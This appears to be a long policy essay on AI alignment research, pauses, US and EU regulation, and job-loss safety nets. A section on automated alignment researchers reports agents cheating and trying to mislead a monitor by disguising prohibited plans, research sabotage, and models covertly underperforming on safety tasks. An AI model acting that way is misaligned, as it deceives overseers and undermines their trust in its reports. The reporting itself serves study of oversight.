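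The agents' best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking, but only 26% for sycophancy. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts.

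The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which makes it closer to what the experiments tested.

In one experiment that resembled the actual plan, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. That is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated safety audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its method, which probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

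### Who checks the AI researcher?

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the agents' code before it ran, and kept one set of test questions where the agents couldn't access it. They later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a prohibited plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the agents were not trying hard to evade it.

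A misaligned AI researcher might try much harder to sabotage safety research. It could run a slightly unsuitable experiment and report the result accurately, without destroying any data. The damage could then spread to later models, since each one is used to help assess whether its successor is safe.

AISI looked for such sabotage in its simulated company and found none in the four models. Souly and colleagues warn that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that current models do not seem to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covertly doing worse than they could. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

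Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every agent were honest. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test" where the model being tested can read it. The worst errors are likely in work without a clear right answer, like deciding whether the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, and to what extent.

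Combining many results is also difficult, because they may all rest on the same false assumption. Suppose a new model passes ten safety experiments. A safe model would pass all ten, a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each, and the team initially puts the probability of scheming at 20%. If the experiments are independent, ten passes reduce that probability to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would therefore pass them all, the probability falls only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher. Copies of one model, working from the same data and ideas, are especially likely to share an assumption.

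Developers can start by giving agents the work that is easiest to check and having different models and people check it. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest planting errors in a body of research to see whether reviewers find them. If the reviewers miss most of them, nobody should rely on their approval of the rest of the research.

### Would a pause only store up a jump?

All of this research would benefit from more time, but some people worry that slowing AI down would make later progress more sudden. If governments banned more capable models for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train models with far more computing power than before as soon as the ban ended, and capabilities might jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes this overhang objection, looks for similar jumps after delays in other technologies, and finds no clear examples.

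According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a cap on computing power would cause rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifted or evaded it and developers could then catch up to where they would have been without the cap. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by raising the cap in stages.

A full recovery is also unlikely, as *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out. In reply, a commenter on the post estimated that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. The growth rates that Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 imply much less: if chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, the same money buys only 2.7 times as much after three years. Training methods that improve 2.5 times a year would multiply that by 16, if research on them continued during the pause. The combined 43-fold jump equals about 19 months of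 ordinary growth. Developers would still be about 17 months behind where they would have been without the pause, because they would have missed three years in which their spending tripled annually. The jump would be larger if investors had money waiting.

Some people have argued for using up the available computing power as quickly as possible so that no overhang can form. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call this suicidal because alignment is too far from solved.

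### Carlsmith on restraint

In a 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay only for himself, says he thinks some restraint will be necessary if alignment is hard, but that a long pause would be difficult to maintain. By one estimate, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, and believes a large coalition of countries could probably make one work for at least a few years.

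He takes the downsides of a pause seriously. Enforcing one worldwide could concentrate dangerous amounts of power in one project or country, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. An international body that approved new models might also have to see each country's most valuable technical secrets, which rivals could then steal. People would also keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. By his rough estimates of these background risks, a year of delay is worthwhile in an ideal world if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

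Carlsmith would use the extra time mainly for alignment research done by AI, so his version of restraint has to leave researchers with capable models and enough computing power to run them. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent and have those people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade.

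He also prefers conditions that apply again at each new level of capability and that developers have a realistic chance of meeting. If developers had to prove safety formally, the delay could do more harm than it prevented. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one big pause, after which the race resumes as before.

### Taking turns

OpenAI tried something like this in the summer of 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI set the conditions itself and decided when it had met them, but it was practical to strengthen and test safeguards before the largest run.

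The workable approach may be to alternate between capability and alignment work. Developers would build a slightly more capable model, keep it contained while researchers find and correct its faults, and continue only when there is good evidence that the corrections work. Researchers would then have the capable models that Amodei says they need to study, and each capability gain would still wait for safety work on the last one.

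The steps would probably have to be smaller than they are now. Anthropic needed about five months in 2026 to find and correct the worst faults of Mythos 5. At the recent average rate, the best models gain about six points on Epoch's index in five months, while the gap between Sonnet 5 and the model it aligned was about two points. If each two-point step took five months, progress would slow to about a third of its recent rate. Two points is only the gap that Chen and colleagues tested, and nobody knows how large a step is safe.

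Each round of safety research may also take longer. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They suggest training AI to predict a new model's failures from what researchers know about earlier ones, so that slow experiments can start with the most likely problems. Developers would need to be most cautious, and take the smallest steps, as models approached the ability to resist correction, because they might not be able to fix a mistake made at that stage.

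## Can regulation be ready in time?

A company that takes small steps voluntarily, as OpenAI did in the summer, can switch to bigger ones when a rival gets ahead. A government could make the small steps compulsory through regulation, but only if it had the legal powers, staff and tests before it needed them. In December 2026 the United States still had no federal law requiring companies to test their most capable models. California had a transparency law in force, and the European Union (EU) had a much broader law but had postponed part of it.

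### From first proposal to enforcement

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
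| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| US executive order on AI | Spring 2026 | June 2026 | Voluntary | – |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | July 2026 | Not adopted | – | – |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU then scrambled to add rules for generative models. A quicker process would have produced a law that did not cover these models. The EU later postponed most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

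California took only a year to pass SB 53, but its sponsor had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which SB 53 does not require. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York also removed such a duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Both states acted quickly partly because they dropped the provisions that were hardest to agree on. But Illinois kept compulsory outside audits in SB 315, a similar law it approved in 2026.

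The federal government began to act after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April 2026. About two months later, the White House issued an executive order that only invites companies to let the government test their models before release. In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

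Seven weeks from draft to bill is very fast for Congress, but the FRONTIER Act then slowed down. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in late August that one of the bill's sponsors was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the newly elected Congress takes over in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

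The new Congress may be more willing to act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They add that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take and that states may move faster.

### How drug and aviation law developed

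The history of regulating older technologies suggests that legislatures can act quickly after a disaster but seldom act before one. In 1906 Congress banned mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to test them before sale. In autumn 1937 a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the maker had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. About eight months later, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

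Congress could act quickly in 1938 because it had been arguing over a new drug bill since 1933. The FRONTIER Act might be useful in the same way even if it lapses, because legislators could revive a finished text after a serious accident.

Aviation regulators took longer to get effective powers. A powered aeroplane crash first killed a passenger in 1908, but Congress did not give the federal government power to license pilots and inspect aircraft until 1926. In 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, Congress created the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

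By these standards, Congress is not yet late. Only five months have passed since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack did little damage. But if Congress waits for a comparable AI disaster, it is assuming the country can recover from the first one, as it did from each of these earlier disasters.

### What a regulator needs besides a law

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government office, before public release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint line by line and finds that many of its requirements depend on test methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist.

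Khan's strongest criticism is that if CAISI missed its deadline, for lack of staff or any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. The requirement is therefore weakest when the most new models are arriving. Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model every three weeks and has six weeks from submission to finish. If five companies submit models on the same day, it completes two evaluations in time, and the other three companies can release their models untested.

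American drug law once had a similar rule. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug.

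Khan suggests that an evaluator that misses its deadline could get a limited extension. In the example above, the last company would wait 15 weeks, nine more than the deadline allows. AI companies would then have a reason to want a well-funded evaluator, whereas automatic release gives them a reason to prefer an overworked one. But an evaluator that could extend its deadline indefinitely could block a model by doing nothing, so the law would have to limit the extension.

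More staff would not be enough, because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. Models also increasingly suspect when someone is testing them, a problem for developers that government testers would face too. Even definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

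Staff are scarce because most people who know how to evaluate these models work for the companies that build them. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulty with that budget would be competing with the companies' salaries, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but provides no money for the office.

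The bill would leave most of the assessment to licensed private evaluators. Khan questions whether this is necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI warns that auditors may compete to be lenient if AI companies choose and pay them, as Illinois law allows. Federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules could prevent this, and he thinks states lack the capacity to run such a system. But according to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, California passed laws that month to certify evaluators and register AI auditors.

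Private evaluators cannot entirely replace the government. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government always keep the authority to act when these evaluators fail.

Evaluators also need access to the models. By June CAISI had agreements to test models from five leading companies before release, but these were voluntary. Without a right of access, a government tester could face the same limit as METR's investigators at OpenAI, who could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack.

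### The power to block a model

A government without a suitable law may improvise. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, its new public model. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He leaves open whether the decision was justified, but objects that the government seemed caught by surprise, used powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no chance to contest the decision beforehand.

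The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a purpose-built power in its place. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
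2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. If the risk remains, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The power over internal use would let the government stop a developer from using a dangerous model to build the next one, which laws that can only block a release don't allow. But the time limits are tight. A full provisional order and one final order last about four and a half months, and Anthropic needed about five to find and correct the worst faults of Mythos 5.

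The bill would probably have done more to reveal the Hugging Face attack than to stop it. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is harmed. But the attack did minimal damage, so the Secretary could have issued an order only after concluding that a far worse incident was imminent.

### The case against early rules

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can control it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Policymakers who act on early evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence,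 a risk may emerge too quickly for them to respond.

Critics of early regulation emphasise how little regulators know. Amodei calls this the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge spread among millions of people. Amodei accepts that the point applied to AI in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic could see that future models might help someone build a biological weapon, but it did not know how best to test for this or prevent it, and a legislator would have known even less.

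Rules also age quickly. Many laws identify dangerous models by how much computing power went into training them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all start at 10²⁶ operations. CSIS found that in May 2026 only three models on Epoch AI's list of notable models were above that line, while about 15 were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Better training methods make the line less useful each year. If methods become r times as efficient annually, the computing power needed for a given ability after t years is

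C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Bengio and colleagues put r, the factor by which the required computation falls each year, at 2.5. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 4 × 10²⁵ a year from now and about 10²⁵ in two and a half years. The ability would be just as dangerous, but the law would no longer cover a model that reached it with so few operations. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. EU officials, by contrast, can designate a smaller model as dangerous.

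Legislators can also focus on whichever technique has recently been in the news. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that alarmed American policymakers. According to CSIS, concern about R1 probably explains why an early version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Developers could have built small, powerful models in other ways. New York removed the provision before the governor signed the act.

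A bad rule is harder to remove once it is law. In 1865 the British Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament later dropped the flag but kept the walker, and it did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, after the first petrol cars had arrived. An AI rule could last even longer if large companies had already paid to comply and saw that it kept out smaller rivals. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's blueprint, under which a growing start-up would have to pay for audits and evaluations just as it began to compete with the leaders.

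A federal law could also do harm by removing state laws too soon. Congress can override state law on the day an act passes, but building an evaluator takes years. In the meantime, companies might be subject to neither state law nor evaluation. Khan considers this the main danger in OpenAI's plan. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposed it as written because it would have overridden too many state laws.

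These are good reasons to delay writing a detailed rulebook, but much weaker reasons to delay hiring and training evaluators. Collingridge himself recommended choices that are easy to correct later, which favors rules that governments can easily revise.

### Regulating in stages

Amodei's change of position between 2025 and 2026 is an example of how this could work. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A disclosure rule does little harm if the feared danger never appears, and it gives regulators information they lack. The plan was to use the resulting evidence to design narrower and stricter rules later.

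Transparency laws produce less evidence when companies disclose very little. Bullock points out that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. The law gives California no realistic way to demand more.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence justified the next stage, because the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview had convinced him that the risks were no longer hypothetical. He now wanted compulsory FAA-style testing, done by either a government agency or authorised private organisations. The government would be able to block or reverse a release, and developers would have to protect their models from theft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Six weeks later the FRONTIER Act included a power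 to suspend models, so what is politically possible can also change quickly.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist, so the framework would start with developers' own assessments and require each developer to bring in at least one outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage. To keep the rules current, an agency would review each year which developers the law covers, and could eventually base coverage on what models can do.

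Anthropic left open whether a government agency could block a model directly or would have to persuade a court. In October the company circulated a draft bill that would have required going to court. According to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The June framework had suggested acting whenever an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, imminent or not. The October draft would also have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier. After safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

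A larger weakness of regulating in stages is that each stage needs a new law. Amodei declared transparency insufficient less than nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. In June he worried that even governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. Six months later, Congress has not enacted the second stage, and he thinks a third, with controls closer to those on nuclear materials, may be needed relatively soon.

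Governments could avoid part of this delay by enacting the later stages in advance and leaving them inactive until there is evidence of danger, much as Bengio and colleagues proposed. The FRONTIER Act's power to issue emergency orders, for example, would exist from the start, but the Secretary could use it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the trigger for using such powers depends on a test that models can recognise, it may never go off, and if it is too sensitive, officials could block harmless models. A law could reduce both problems by letting officials act on several kinds of evidence, including incidents in real use, and by letting companies appeal quickly.

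Expiry dates also protect against bad rules. If a testing requirement lapses after three years, its supporters have to show that it worked, without its opponents needing the votes to repeal it. But good rules can also lapse, as when Congress let a 2015 law that helped companies share information about cyberattacks expire for several weeks during a budget dispute in autumn 2025. It would be safer to let the detailed requirements expire but keep the agency, its staff and its emergency powers.

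### The earliest realistic date

If the new Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged in March 2027, officials would have until about September to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing private evaluators. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers before that deadline.

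Even March is an optimistic date, because Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. They would also need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth, and ten days later he and the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord.

The emergency power could be ready much sooner than the rest, because the House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary issue a provisional order without waiting for a technical assessment. The United States could therefore have the power in 2027 to stop a dangerous model, but no reliable way to recognise one. The Secretary would have to rely mainly on incident reports and companies' own tests, along with whatever CAISI's small staff could check.

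## Can social safety nets be ready in time?

Income support can come later than the power to stop a dangerous model, because workers lose their jobs only as AI spreads through the economy. Governments may need all that extra time. The first countries to industrialise took decades to protect workers from the upheaval, and even rich countries still struggle to pay millions of newly jobless people quickly.

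### How long earlier safety nets took

The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%. But the period of slow wage growth lasted 60 years, so many people spent their whole working lives in an economy that was growing much faster than their pay. Parliament did little to help them, and in 1834 it even tried to restrict poor relief for healthy adults to those who would enter a workhouse.

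The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck built the first national system of social insurance, introducing sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. He did this partly to draw workers away from the socialist movement. Germany added unemployment insurance, the part most relevant to AI, in 1927, 38 years after pensions.

In the United States, the Great Depression began in 1929 and unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, which gave states a strong financial reason to set up unemployment insurance. Most states paid their first benefits in 1938, about nine years after the crash. In the meantime, the government ran emergency relief and public jobs programs, which it also had to create during the crisis.

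### What happened in 2020

Rich countries already have some of the systems they would need to pay people quickly. The US Congress passed its main pandemic relief law on 27 March 2020, and the tax agency began depositing payments of up to $1,200 per adult about two weeks later. By early June it had made about 159 million payments. It could move this fast because it had most people's incomes and many of their bank details from their tax returns.

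Unemployment benefits were harder, because each state runs its own scheme, often on decades-old computer systems. Some members of Congress wanted to replace each worker's lost pay exactly, but many states could not have calculated individual amounts in time, so Congress added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefit. A worker who had earned $600 a week and received half of it from the state now got $900. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned.

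Anthropic (2026) recalls in its *Economic Policy Framework* that state systems could not keep up with the number of claims, took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Many states still use those systems.

A government can therefore pay everyone the same amount within weeks, but it can match support to each person's losses only if it has already built a system to do so.

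### What has AI done to jobs so far?

In late 2026 the US job market was weak but far from a crisis. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force.

The best evidence that AI affects employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million Americans. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with or take over. Software development and customer service rank high. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10%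 in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The shortfall comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and much less from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with a task.

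Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for differences in education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data, which over-represent large firms. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

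*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who have no degree. This holds even when the count includes people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. That person may earn much less for years without qualifying for unemployment insurance.

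Workers' share of income is also at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that pay and benefits made up 53.0% of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. On a measure that covers the whole economy, the share was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year below half since 1929.

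Most of this decline happened too early for AI to have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the non-farm share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of the 13 points lost since 1960 were lost before generative AI existed. Economists usually blame weaker unions, the movement of factories abroad and earlier automation. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains behind the recent fall also largely predate the AI boom.

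Officials and AI companies read the evidence in much the same way. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, sees "relatively little displacement" so far but wants the country to prepare for serious disruption, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and saw no significant impact in the United States, Fortune (2026) reported in July. His findings contrast with the 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. That forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge it.

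### How the main proposals work

Wage insurance encourages people to take a new job even if it pays less. An American scheme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference in wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would have received $5,000 in each year. Researchers compared workers just above the age limit with workers just below it, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner. Anthropic notes that the scheme appears to have paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. In the Canadian trial, the government's offer to replace 75% of lost earnings made little difference. Wage insurance also depends on people being able to find another job.

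Retention incentives reward employers for keeping staff. They can preserve jobs in a recession, but the government usually cannot tell which workers a company would have kept anyway. If a company with 1,000 employees plans to lay off 50, a credit of $5,000 for every employee costs $5 million, or $100,000 for each job saved. Anthropic would limit the credit to workers who move into substantially different roles when their employer adopts AI, which should reduce the waste. But companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how much a role had changed. The US pandemic retention credit attracted so much fraud that the IRS stopped processing new claims in September 2023.

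Retraining is popular with politicians but has modest results. Anthropic's review of 56 randomised American studies finds that employment rises by two to three percentage points among people offered a place. At that rate, if the government offered training to a million displaced workers, an extra 20,000 to 30,000 of them would be in work.

Capital accounts give people investments that could grow as AI raises profits. Congress created a version in 2025, in which the government contributes $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028. Amodei points out that these accounts can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend them to adults, starting with young people and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and to let them hold shares in AI companies.

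Accounts of this size would help little in an early crisis. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,160 in three years and $2,400 in 18. A person would need $240,000 to draw $12,000 a year from the same return. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion near-term job losses, but proposes starting them now because they need time to grow.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. The largest American trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. The people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, equal to about an eighth of the payments. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. In the second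 year they worked about six days more than people on ordinary benefits, but the government changed the rules for those benefits halfway through the trial, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Both trials took place in economies with plenty of jobs, and everyone involved knew the payments would end. The trials are fair evidence that a basic income does not make most people stop working, but poor evidence about a country where AI has taken many jobs, because people there would have less work to give up. They also did not test the taxes a national scheme would need.

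### Two companies' plans

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 sorts these measures by how bad unemployment gets:

| Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who cannot find a first job |
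| Above any past peak | Lasting income support with a common minimum, and possibly a basic income, public investment funds and new taxes |

At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that make companies replace workers more slowly. The rules would have to cover every company, because one that held back alone would lose business to the rest. At the highest level, benefits would no longer depend on people's old wages and would move towards the same minimum for everyone. Anthropic reasons that it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier when both have been out of work for several years.

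The framework is least specific about unemployment beyond past peaks, when the need for support would be greatest. Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI, but says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that scenario. It has committed $200 million to addressing job displacement, though Fortune (2026) found few details of how it would spend the money.

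OpenAI had published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* two months earlier. Its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes a national fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, a shift of taxes towards capital, and benefits that people keep when they change jobs. OpenAI would first make existing programmes work properly, then add cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds". It doesn't specify those thresholds, while Anthropic offers provisional ones. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory.

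Alaska has something like the national fund. It invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI's plan was a cover for avoiding regulation, according to Fortune (2026). The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) accepted that safety nets will probably need updating but objected to expanding programmes that it thinks have failed. It also doubted that a government with badly underfunded pensions should manage a national fund. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, feared that the plan would entangle large AI companies with the state.

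The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues that support should go to all unemployed people, including those who cannot prove that AI took their jobs. The American scheme for workers displaced by trade required proof that trade was the cause, and workers had to petition the government and wait for a decision. Proof would be even harder to get for AI, because its clearest effect so far may be that some young people never get hired. Economists with millions of payroll records cannot yet say how many of those jobs AI removed, so a benefits office could not determine whether AI was the reason one applicant was not hired.

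### What would a basic income cost?

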